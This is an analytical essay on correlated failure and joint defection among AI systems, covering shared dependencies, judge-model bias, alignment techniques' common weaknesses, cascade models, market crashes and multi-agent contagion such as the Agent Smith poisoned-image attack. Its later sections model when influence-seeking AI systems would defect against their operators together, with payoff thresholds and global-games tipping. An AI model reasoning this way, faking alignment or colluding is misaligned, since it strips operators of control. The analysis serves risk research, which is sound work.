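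The three copies protected Amazon against the failure of one copy but not against a flaw in how the copies worked together. Customers who had bought software from several companies that all relied on the same AWS region were in a similar position. A customer may not know about such a dependency, because it can be several contracts away. These customers would have underestimated $\beta$ in the beta-factor calculation.

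An outage like this causes a correlated breakdown even though many of the affected programs are not faulty. A software vendor can also cause one by sending a faulty update to every customer on the same night. Neither event gives the systems aims of their own. If an attacker took over the vendor and used an update to turn its products against their owners, the aim would be the attacker's. But an outage that stopped people from monitoring or shutting down their systems could create an opportunity for any influence-seeking systems still running.

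Systems may also rely on the same input. Suppose four towns on a river control their floodgates with four unrelated programs, all of which read one gauge upstream. Debris jams the gauge at a low reading, so when the river rises, none of the programs closes its gates. Each program responds correctly to the reading it receives. A second gauge would help only if the same debris could not jam it too.

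Accurate inputs could set off a correlated defection. In the earlier property example, agents at many firms took the deposits after a cyberattack left banks unable to reverse transfers. News of the attack would reach all the agents at about the same time, and each could work out separately that nobody could take the money back. It is less clear whether that would be enough for many systems to act together without any agreement between them.

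### Shared weaknesses in the safeguards

Operators could use one AI system to catch another's mistakes, but that works poorly if the two make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

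All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

Similarity may also limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, a method called weak-to-strong generalization. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the gap in accuracy. They acknowledge that this does not establish cause and effect, which would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

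The methods developers use to align a model may also share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines this problem for defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still hold. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten will fail with probability $10^{-10}$. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, the same as with a single safeguard.

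Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs; a version in which an AI system does the rating; and weak-to-strong generalization. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Advances in capability could defeat the first because people cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own abilities, and the other two if a new model were suddenly much more capable than the one judging it. All three could also fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer were no easier than producing one, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. Collusion between AI systems could defeat only the two that use AI feedback.

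Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, is less vulnerable to faked good behaviour. Representation engineering, which finds and adjusts internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to early deception but has few of debate's other weaknesses. Dung and Mai consider the combination promising, but both techniques still depend on how training carries over to new situations, and it is not yet known whether debate works in practice. They found the fewest weaknesses in two techniques that would make systems much more expensive or less capable, so companies have a reason to avoid them.

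Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. It is also inconsistent in places. The text accepts that iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, could lead to deception and collusion, but the summary table marks the method as safe from both. Still, many developers routinely train their models with human feedback. If this method stopped working on a new generation of models at one company, it might stop working at others at about the same time. Many products could then share a weakness that no single company had reason to think was widespread.

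### Might all the systems be misaligned together?

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time would probably be similar enough to be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree. He thought this could happen even if AI developed slowly and many organizations used it, so his argument fits a gradual scenario like Christiano's.

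Hubinger's argument was mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one can afford to run many copies and adapt them to different tasks. Most organizations will find it cheaper to license an existing model than to train their own. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign model will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers will use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which could inherit the same flaws. Reckless newcomers may eventually build something different, but Hubinger expected their models to be too far behind to matter much.

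If Hubinger was right, testing one product might reveal a lot about the others, but a flaw the tests missed would be in almost all of them. He also thought that deceptive systems with similar aims would find it easier to wait and defect together, so people might never get a warning shot from one that acted too early.

One reader replied that Hubinger had not made clear what the systems would have in common. The reader suggested that they might use the same learning algorithms but different fine-tuning data, which might affect their alignment. Hubinger thought that once a model was general enough, fine-tuning would mostly direct it to a task it could already do, without changing whether it was really trying to do what people wanted.

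Later experiments on emergent misalignment, which Dung and Mai discuss, count against Hubinger on this point. Fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, so two products built on the same base model could differ greatly in safety. But the experiments also suggest another common cause of failure. If a base model is easily pushed into bad behaviour, many customers could independently push it there by making similar mistakes in fine-tuning.

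The reader also expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would work to align them, not because the systems had similar designs. People might also learn from problems in earlier models and fix them in later models, which would weaken the link between generations. Hubinger was less hopeful because organizations often copy what others have done even after someone has shown it is unsafe.

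There is also some technical evidence that separately trained models converge. Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington, among others, reported in 2020 that once neural networks pass a certain size, their predictions vary less from one training run to the next. But models that make similar predictions on test data may not have similar aims, and small differences between them could still matter in unusual conditions.

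A group of AI systems might be misaligned even if each system were aligned. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents can act in misaligned ways even when each agent has had alignment training.

Diversity makes it less likely that all the systems are misaligned at once, but more likely that at least one is. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If they are so similar that either all are misaligned or none is, there is a 10% chance that all ten are. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned falls to $10^{-10}$, but the chance that at least one is rises from 10% to 65%. Diversity is therefore better if people and the other nine systems can contain a misaligned one, but worse if a single misaligned system could do irreversible damage.

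King's College London reported in *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* that researchers consider perfect alignment mathematically impossible. They argue that people should manage misalignment by maintaining many competing AI systems that can balance and correct one another. This presumably works only if the systems have different weaknesses, and buying them from different companies may not ensure that.

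## How one failure spreads to other systems

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a crash in which a local shock disrupts a few automated systems, and their failures disrupt others that the shock did not reach. Such a cascade does not need a common cause that affects many systems directly. It can spread between systems that share no model, supplier or measure, provided that some of them act on what others produce.

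### How an odd output becomes an unfamiliar input

Suppose a storm closes a port for a week. A program that books freight has no record of the port ever closing, so it hires every truck in the region at whatever price the drivers ask. Diesel orders triple along the motorways, and a fuel distributor's program sends its reserves there. Two hundred kilometres inland, where the weather is fine, a dairy's program requests trucks to collect milk and receives no offers. Its records contain no week without offers, so it treats the missing price as zero. Because transport now appears to be free, it tells farmers it will collect twice as much milk as usual.

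The storm directly affected only the freight program. The fuel program arguably did its job well. The dairy's program had records of several storms, but none of a market that another program had emptied. Christiano's cascade consists of many such steps.

Such a chain can break at any link. A dairy manager who saw a transport cost of zero would call someone, and a program that rejected blank values would also stop the spread. Most odd outputs today probably end in an error message or a phone call. A shared base model makes a failure more likely to spread at each link, because programs built on the same model tend to mishandle the same inputs.

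A joint failure can also begin without any system misbehaving first. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "accidental steering". In his toy model, a measure tracks the goal up to some level $a$, and pushing the measure higher harms the goal. No agent can push the system to $a$ alone, but together they can.

Suppose four coastal farms pump from one aquifer, and seawater seeps in once the water level drops by more than a metre. A program controls each farm's pumping and can lower the level by at most 40 centimetres. Each program has correctly learned that, within that range, more water means a better crop. When all four pump as much as they can in a dry month, the level falls by 1.6 metres and the extra water is salty. Testing each program alone would not reveal the problem.

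### Coupling and complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why some organizations stop such chains and others do not. His interest began with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to Big Think, a plumbing glitch, a maintenance crew's oversight, a stuck-open valve and confusing control room indicators combined to cause it, without any earthquake or attack.

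In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents are close to inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that operators did not foresee and may not be able to see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts another.

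Perrow thought that complex interaction and tight coupling need conflicting kinds of management. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, whereas tightly coupled systems need an immediate response decided in advance. Critics of his theory pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very good safety records. These organizations spend heavily on training and redundancy, which a firm under competitive pressure may not want to pay for.

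Delegation to AI seems likely to strengthen both properties. Programs that act on each other's output within seconds leave less time to intervene, and learned behaviour is harder to predict than a written procedure. Cost-cutting also contributes. Naked Capitalism's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2015) argues that optimizing a system for efficiency removes redundancies that had served as safety margins. The dairy's spare tank and the clerk who used to book its trucks look like waste in an ordinary year. But automation can also loosen coupling, for instance by finding another supplier faster than a person could.

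### A threshold for runaway spread

A simple calculation shows how a small increase in dependence could turn contained failures into runaway ones. Let $R$ be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure then leads to

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures on average, as long as $R$ is below 1. The total is 2 when $R$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to describe whether an infection will die out.

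Suppose that when a system fails, each system that relies on it has a 10% chance of failing too. Then $R$, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, is a tenth of the number of systems that rely on each one. Once $R$ passes 1, a single failure may still die out by chance, but it may also spread without limit. If the number of failures each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for many independent small chances, the probability $s$ of unlimited spread satisfies $s = 1 - e^{-Rs}$.

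| Dependents per system | $R$ | Average total failures | Chance of unlimited growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | no finite average | 0 |
| 11 | 1.1 | no finite average | 18% |
| 12 | 1.2 | no finite average | 31% |
| 15 | 1.5 | no finite average | 58% |

No single firm would have reason to notice a change as small as going from nine dependents to eleven. In the model, the chance of unlimited growth rises smoothly from zero, reaching about 2% at $R = 1.01$ and 9% at $R = 1.05$. In a large but finite economy with random links, the same equation gives the share of systems that a runaway cascade reaches. Just past the threshold, runaway cascades are therefore rare and reach only a small share of systems. At $R = 1.1$, about one failure in six starts a runaway cascade, which takes down about a sixth of the systems.

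A country's approach to the threshold would also be visible, because its accidents would get larger. At $R = 0.5$, a cascade of a hundred or more failures practically never happens. At $R = 0.9$, roughly one initial failure in sixty leads to a cascade that large. These larger accidents could serve as the warning shots that Christiano feared people might not get.

A crisis makes collapse in the model much more sudden. Suppose an earthquake or a cyberattack doubles the chance that a dependent fails, from 10% to 20%. With nine dependents per system, $R$ rises from 0.9 to 1.8, and the chance that a single failure starts a runaway cascade rises from zero to 73%. With five dependents, the same crisis raises $R$ only to 1, and every cascade still dies out. The severity of the crisis needed to start a runaway cascade therefore depends on years of delegation, while the timing depends on when the crisis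 occurs. This fits Christiano's expectation that the crash would come in a period of heightened vulnerability.

The branching calculation assumes that each failure adds its own separate chance of causing another. Physics Today's *The unfolding and control of network cascades* contrasts cascades with the spread of flu because neighbours' effects in a cascade do not simply add up. A pharmacy with three suppliers may manage without one of them but close when it loses two. An estimate of $R$ based on ordinary incidents, in which one supplier fails at a time, would miss such closures entirely.

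### When two networks need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled an abrupt collapse in two networks that depend on each other. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), the 2003 blackout in Italy motivated their work. Power stations relied on a communication network for control, which in turn relied on the power stations for electricity.

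In the model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. The cascade begins when a fraction of the nodes fails at random. Their loss cuts other nodes off from the main cluster, and those nodes stop working. Their partners in the second network then stop too, which breaks up that network and disables more nodes in the first. The process continues until no more nodes fail.

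For two random networks in which each node has $k$ links on average, Buldyrev and colleagues found that both collapse once the fraction of nodes surviving the initial damage falls below

$$p_c = \frac{2.4554}{k}.$$

Just above that point, a fraction of about $1.2564/k$ of all nodes still works, while just below it practically none do. With four links per node, losing 38% of the nodes at the start leaves about 37% of each network working after the cascade, but losing 39% leaves almost nothing. A single network with the same number of links would still have about 54% of its nodes working after losing 39%, and that share would fall smoothly to zero as the initial loss approached 75%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes interdependent systems near the critical point as metastable, because very little extra damage can bring them down.

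The two calculations differ because losses weaken the surviving systems only in the interdependent model. Each loss there removes links that the survivors were relying on, so they become easier to cut off, and the damage returns to the network where it began. The interdependent calculation also starts from a very large shock, the loss of 39% of a network, whereas the branching calculation starts from one failure.

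As networks lose redundancy, the initial loss needed to trigger a collapse shrinks quickly. With an average of 2.5 links per node, a loss of about 2% is enough. If firms trimmed their spare connections year by year to save money, the economy could go from surviving the loss of a third of its systems to collapsing after the loss of 2%, without any dramatic event in between. Of the models in this section, this one comes closest to producing a sudden ending from purely gradual changes.

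The result depends on some strict assumptions, though. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2016) models networks in which small fragments can keep working without the main cluster. The collapse remained abrupt when a fragment needed at least three nodes to work, but became continuous when two were enough. On a grid, where nodes link to their neighbours, there was no collapse when each node depended on a partner close by, a gradual transition when partners were farther apart, and an abrupt collapse when they were farther apart still. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that the collapse also becomes gradual if a small enough share of nodes depends on the other network. A town that can run its own water supply and clinic for a month is the sort of fragment that makes a collapse more gradual.

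In this model, hubs make two interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, although they protect a single network against them. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node is cut off. Many automated services rely on a few large providers, which suggests that the economy has prominent hubs.

"Abrupt" here refers to the amount of damage, not its speed. Buldyrev and colleagues showed that the number of rounds in the cascade grows near the critical point. If each round takes a day, operators might have weeks to reconnect nodes, but if each takes a second, they would have almost no time. Nobody has measured the links, dependencies or round duration for an automated economy, so the model shows that an abrupt collapse is possible but not that it is likely.

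### Three market failures

Financial markets are the best-documented place where automated systems act on each other's output. In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer model lost far more than they had planned for. Many were market-neutral, meaning they held some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should have cancelled out.

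Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week's events. The funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, although share and bond markets as a whole barely moved. On Thursday the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by nearly 3%, and most of the funds kept losing money. On Friday prices rebounded strongly, though not completely. The financial press reported that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

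Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps because losses on its credit investments had led a lender to demand more collateral. This lowered the prices of shares the fund had owned and raised the prices of those it had bet against. Other funds held similar positions, so they lost money, and their own risk rules required them to sell. Their sales moved prices further. Funds with the greatest overlap lost the most, and those that had cut their positions missed part of Friday's rebound.

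The trouble came from many sensible rules for limiting losses, all acting on the same prices. The models that chose the shares had not failed, since prices soon moved back towards the models' predictions. The trouble had also built up gradually, as competition reduced the profits of these strategies for years and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type and found no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier financial crisis, but steady deterioration after that. Few people knew how crowded the strategies had become.

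Khandani and Lo stressed that their hypotheses were tentative and rested on indirect evidence, because the funds would not disclose their trades. In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to point to a brief episode of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. They also concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their capital from 8 August, which left the market less able to absorb the shock when it came.

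The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. The market was already falling because of worries about European debt, according to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

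High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program was set to sell faster when volume rose. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Each program followed its rules, but the selling program could not distinguish this rapid back-and-forth trading from other volume.

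At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, but by then many firms' systems for trading individual shares had paused because prices were moving erratically. Orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3 p.m. Economists still dispute how much the selling program mattered. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including some on that day.

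Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a comparable technical failure in 2012 that did not spread to other firms. On 1 August it installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that staff trying to fix the problem had removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

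Investors rescued Knight within days, and another firm later acquired it. The failure moved the prices of many shares, but the traders on the other side of Knight's mistaken orders mostly gained what Knight lost. The initial error was at least as bad as anything that went wrong inside a single firm in 2007, but the damage spread less because few other firms held positions that a loss at Knight would force them to sell.

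Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from automation into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure does harm at a given level of automation, and the size of the harm. They estimate that a halt within five minutes and human approval for unusual orders would have cut Knight's expected loss by 83%, though the figure rests on probabilities they assumed. Their formula covers any kind of harm, including injury to patients or infrastructure downtime, but it has no separate term for the chance that one firm's failure disables another firm's system. The first firm has little reason to pay to reduce that chance.

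### What AI systems have done so far

Financial regulators have begun to ask whether AI could make episodes like these more common. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and react to a shock in the same way. It also said a trading model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. This second risk is closer to defection than to breakdown, because the model would be pursuing an aim its owners never intended.

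The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed correlated market behaviour and reliance on a few AI suppliers among its main concerns in November 2024. Its October 2025 follow-up found that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring either. The regulators' concerns are mostly forecasts, since only 2% of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported in a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024 involved fully autonomous decisions.

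Experiments with language models as traders have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira gave models roles such as value investor or market maker in a simulated share market. The models followed their instructions whether or not they made money, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. He warned that similar models might respond alike to the same information. Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2025) tested models in a classic laboratory market in which human traders reliably create bubbles. The models mostly priced the asset close to its true value, and their bubbles were smaller than people's.

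Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated a herding experiment with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and less on the crowd than the human participants had, but they could be induced to follow the crowd when told explicitly to maximize profit. Language models may therefore panic less than people while resembling one another more. These experiments tested judgement, whereas the funds of August 2007 sold because their lenders and risk limits left them little choice.

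Tests of AI agents working together show more directly how errors spread. In a 2025 paper on the resilience of groups of language-model agents, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues made one agent in a group produce faulty work and measured how much the group's performance fell. It fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other arrangements they tested.

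*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), by researchers at Google, MIT and elsewhere, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, errors grew 17.2-fold relative to a single agent. With a central coordinator, they grew 4.4-fold. The separate agents did not communicate, so the larger figure reflects the lack of checking more than errors spreading between agents.

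The spread of an attack through agents can closely match the branching model. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues put one doctored image into the memory of a single agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs and shared images, and the image made each agent that received it misbehave and pass it on. Nearly all of them were infected within a few dozen rounds. Gu and colleagues also worked out that a defence would contain the attack if agents recovered fast enough relative to the rate of infection, which amounts to bringing $R$ below 1. But they had optimized the image to spread, and an accidental error would rarely be so contagious.

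Evidence from real infrastructure is thin. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, coded 226 sources and found only 23 on failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They note that these counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often incidents occur. They expect AI to speed up cascades because physical failures often take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond, while failures passing through software may spread as fast as the automation runs. They also warn that two protective systems could react to each other and amplify a disturbance, much as the funds' risk limits did in 2007.

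### Would an automated economy recover as markets do?

Both market cascades ended quickly, but the reasons may not carry over to other parts of an automated economy. In 2010 an exchange could stop trading for five seconds without hurting anyone. A hospital, a water supply or an air traffic system cannot stop while engineers look for the fault. Some infrastructure can be divided to contain a failure. The Conversation's *When things go wrong in an automated world* describes "islanding", in which a smart electricity grid disconnects a section. Islanding works only if the section can run on its own, the same condition that made the collapse gradual in the models of Di Muro and colleagues.

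Halts can also make a failure worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. On the fourth day of trading under the rule, the market hit the limit within half an hour of opening, apparently because traders rushed to sell before it closed, and the authorities withdrew the rule that night. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in individual shares and funds. Each halted share left traders without a price they needed to value the funds that held it. A safeguard that pauses one system can likewise give unusual input to every system that depends on it.

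Markets recover partly because falling prices attract buyers. The shares that funds dumped in August 2007 were still claims on sound companies, so outside investors who had cash and stayed calm could profit by buying them, which helped restore prices. A failing ambulance dispatch service does not attract help in this way. Someone may eventually make money by replacing it, but not within an afternoon. The exchanges could also cancel their worst trades, but nobody can undo the harm from delayed ambulances.

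The analogy can also make an automated economy look more fragile than it would be, because share trading is one of the most tightly coupled activities, with thousands of programs reading the same prices many times a second. Most businesses have more slack, such as stocks of goods, contracts, and customers who will wait a few days. The dairy's mistake would spoil some milk and annoy some farmers, who would phone to complain. It is unclear how much of that slack would remain after several decades in which removing it saved money.

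Outside help also has to come from parties the failure hasn't affected. In 2007 and 2010, some investors were not using the strategies or programs in trouble, so they could step in. If automated systems run most of the economy, the systems best placed to step in during a cascade may be automated too. A proxy optimizer would help if its measure rewarded helping. The cascade might give an influence-seeking system its best chance yet to gain influence.

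## Why many systems might turn against their operators at once

The selling programs of 2007 and 2010 gained nothing from the crashes they helped cause, but correlated defection requires systems that expect to gain by ceasing to cooperate. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano thinks influence-seeking systems will expect such a gain once people can no longer recover, but he does not work out how large it would have to be or why separate systems would act at the same time.

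### The choice facing one system

Suppose an influence-seeking system values every outcome by the influence it ends up with. If it stays loyal, it keeps 10 units. If it defects and succeeds, it gets 15, and if it defects and fails, its operators shut it down and it gets 0. With a chance $p$ of success, defecting is worth $15p$ on average, so the system defects if $p$ is above 2/3. For any payoffs, the condition is

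$$p > \frac{V_{\text{stay}} - V_{\text{fail}}}{V_{\text{success}} - V_{\text{fail}}}.$$

While people can still rebuild, $p$ is close to zero, because a system that seized a port would lose it when the old staff came back. Losing that ability therefore raises $p$. A crisis can also lower the value of staying, because customers disappear, budgets shrink, and frightened operators may switch off systems they would have kept in a normal year.

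If a shock halves the value of staying to 5, the threshold for defecting falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A system that estimates its chance of success at 1/2 would stay before the shock and defect after it, even though its aims and estimate are unchanged. A thousand systems with the same payoffs and the same estimate would all defect together.

These payoffs leave out some things that might hold a system back. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI system's best "rogue" option with its best alternative. He asks how satisfied the system is with the alternative, how much it values the power it could gain, and how much it dislikes both what it would have to do on the way and failing. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with even odds of getting away with it. She might refuse because she likes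 her job, thinks stealing is wrong, doesn't want to live on the run, or fears prison.

Carlsmith complains that arguments about AI risk often go straight from "power would be useful to this system" to "this system will seize power". That inference is easy only if success is nearly certain and the system has many ways to seize power, because it can then ignore the consequences of failure and avoid any method it dislikes. In less extreme cases, the conclusion depends on details such as the chance of success, the consequences of failure and how much the system dislikes the available methods. The system must also be able to plan, and it must care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An agent that has to finish a piece of code in ten minutes may not have time to benefit from stolen computing power.

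### Would the strongest systems keep the peace?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments under *What failure looks like* that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He expected them to police one another and strengthen the safeguards. For example, a system that already holds 14 units would risk them for 15 only if its chance of success were above 93%.

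Ngo compared this to every world leader launching a coup at the same time. The world might already be unable to recover from that, but it is very unlikely to happen, because the leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and commit themselves that kept working after the catastrophe.

How well the objection applies in a crisis depends on how the crisis affects the strong systems. The table shows the minimum chance of success each system needs before it defects. Each gets 15 from success and 0 from failure, before any extra loss.

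| System | Needed before the shock | Needed after staying loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 10 units | 67% | 33% |
| Holds 14 units | 93% | 47% |
| Holds 10 units, and breaking the rules costs it 3 whether or not it succeeds | 87% | 53% |
| Holds 10 units, but is cautious (values influence by its square root) | 82% | 58% |

If the shock halves the value of staying for everyone, a strong system that put its chance of success at 1/2 defects along with the weak ones. If the shock costs it only a seventh of its influence, it would still need an 80% chance to defect, so it stays. Ngo's objection also assumes that strong systems have little more to gain. A system that holds 14 units of influence and could win 21 needs only a 67% chance, the same as the ordinary system. The objection is most convincing when influence has a ceiling and the leading systems are near it.

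In the last two rows, a modest reluctance to break rules, or ordinary caution, is enough to keep a system loyal through the shock at even odds. Developers might therefore prevent a joint defection without making every system perfectly trustworthy. But training would have to produce those traits in influence-seeking systems, and the traits would have to hold in conditions the systems had never met.

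Wei Dai was not sure of Christiano's argument either, but he suggested reasons it might hold. Past a certain level of influence, a catastrophe might be a faster or more certain way for the systems to gain more. They might predict that people would otherwise organize to take back influence from them, which would make continuing to cooperate worth less than it seems today. They might expect to seize a lot of human property during the disruption. Or people might voluntarily give them more power in the hope that they would deal with the emergency.

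Dai also doubted that a joint defection needs strong coordination, and gave China's warlord era as an example. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, the central government lost control of much of the army. Many commanders already had their own troops and revenue, and they became rulers of their own territories. They did this without all agreeing on a common plan, because obedience had become worth less to each of them at about the same time and nobody was left who could punish disobedience.

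The comparison supports Dai on timing but is less useful for predicting the outcome. The warlords spent much of the next decade fighting one another, and in 1928 the Nationalists reunified the country, at least in name. Every side consisted of people, so humans never lost control of China. If AI systems defected in this way, their rivalry might give people a chance to recover by allying with some against others, or it might do as much damage as a coordinated attack.

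Dai thought most of Ngo's world leaders could not see how coordinated coups would serve their values better than the power they already had. On this view, they are held back more by a lack of motive than by a lack of coordination, and their motives can change.

Ngo answered that the main issue was whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe and would likely benefit from it could coordinate despite opposition from other systems. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company does today, but fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. A few hundred firms would need many allies to overthrow a state, while a handful of large countries could upend the world order on their own.

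Dai asked Ngo whether systems wouldn't eventually cross that threshold if nobody solved alignment. The main alternative Dai saw was that the systems would expect to end up with nearly everything anyway and so have no reason to "rock the boat", which he considered almost as bad. Ngo said he was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way. He thought systems would probably cross the threshold but was quite uncertain, because it depended on details such as whether attack is easier than defence, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, how the systems govern themselves, and whether they are willing to take gambles at even odds.

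### How private decisions can tip together

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, but a system's chance of success depends on what the other systems do. When a takeover needs half of the systems, they all stay loyal if each expects the others to, because defecting would fail. They all defect if each expects the others to defect, because success then looks certain. Both outcomes are stable, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs. Christiano's change of incentives makes a joint defection possible, but it does not explain why the systems would move from one outcome to the other.

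Economists have studied the same problem in bank runs and attacks on currencies. A speculator who sells a currency profits only if enough others sell too. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate view of the situation. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied these to currency crises. They showed that a little private uncertainty can leave only one stable outcome, in which everyone acts once conditions pass a certain point.

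Let $d$ be the share of AI systems that must defect for a takeover to succeed. A country with good manual backups has a high $d$. Each system has a fairly accurate estimate of $d$ and defects if the estimate is below some cutoff. Consider a system whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. Systems with lower estimates will defect and those with higher ones won't, but this system can't tell how its estimate ranks among the others. If it has no other information about $d$, every rank is equally likely, and so is every share of defectors from none to all. The chance that at least a share $d$ will defect is then $1-d$.

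The system on the cutoff is undecided, so its expected gain from defecting must equal the value of staying:

$$15(1-d) = 10, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Almost all of the systems defect when a takeover needs less than a third of them, and almost none do when it needs more. If a shock halves the value of staying loyal, the threshold rises to two thirds under the same equation. A country where a takeover needs half of the systems would then go from almost complete loyalty to almost complete defection.

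A gradual change could have the same effect as a shock. If the value of staying fell from 10 to 5 over several years, hardly any system in that country would defect until the value reached $15(1-\tfrac{1}{2}) = 7.5$, and then nearly all of them would. This sudden ending would occur only among systems that already seek influence. If only half of the systems do, the tipping points fall to 1/6 before the shock and 1/3 after it, and the country where half of the systems must defect to succeed is safe in both cases.

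If the systems all see the same very accurate public information, however, both outcomes can become stable again, and the theory no longer predicts which will occur. In 2004 Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory on people in a laboratory. The participants settled on cutoffs, which moved with the payoffs as the theory predicted, but they attacked somewhat more readily than it implied when everyone had the same information. It is unclear whether AI systems would reason this way about a takeover, because the participants had many rounds to learn from and a takeover happens once.

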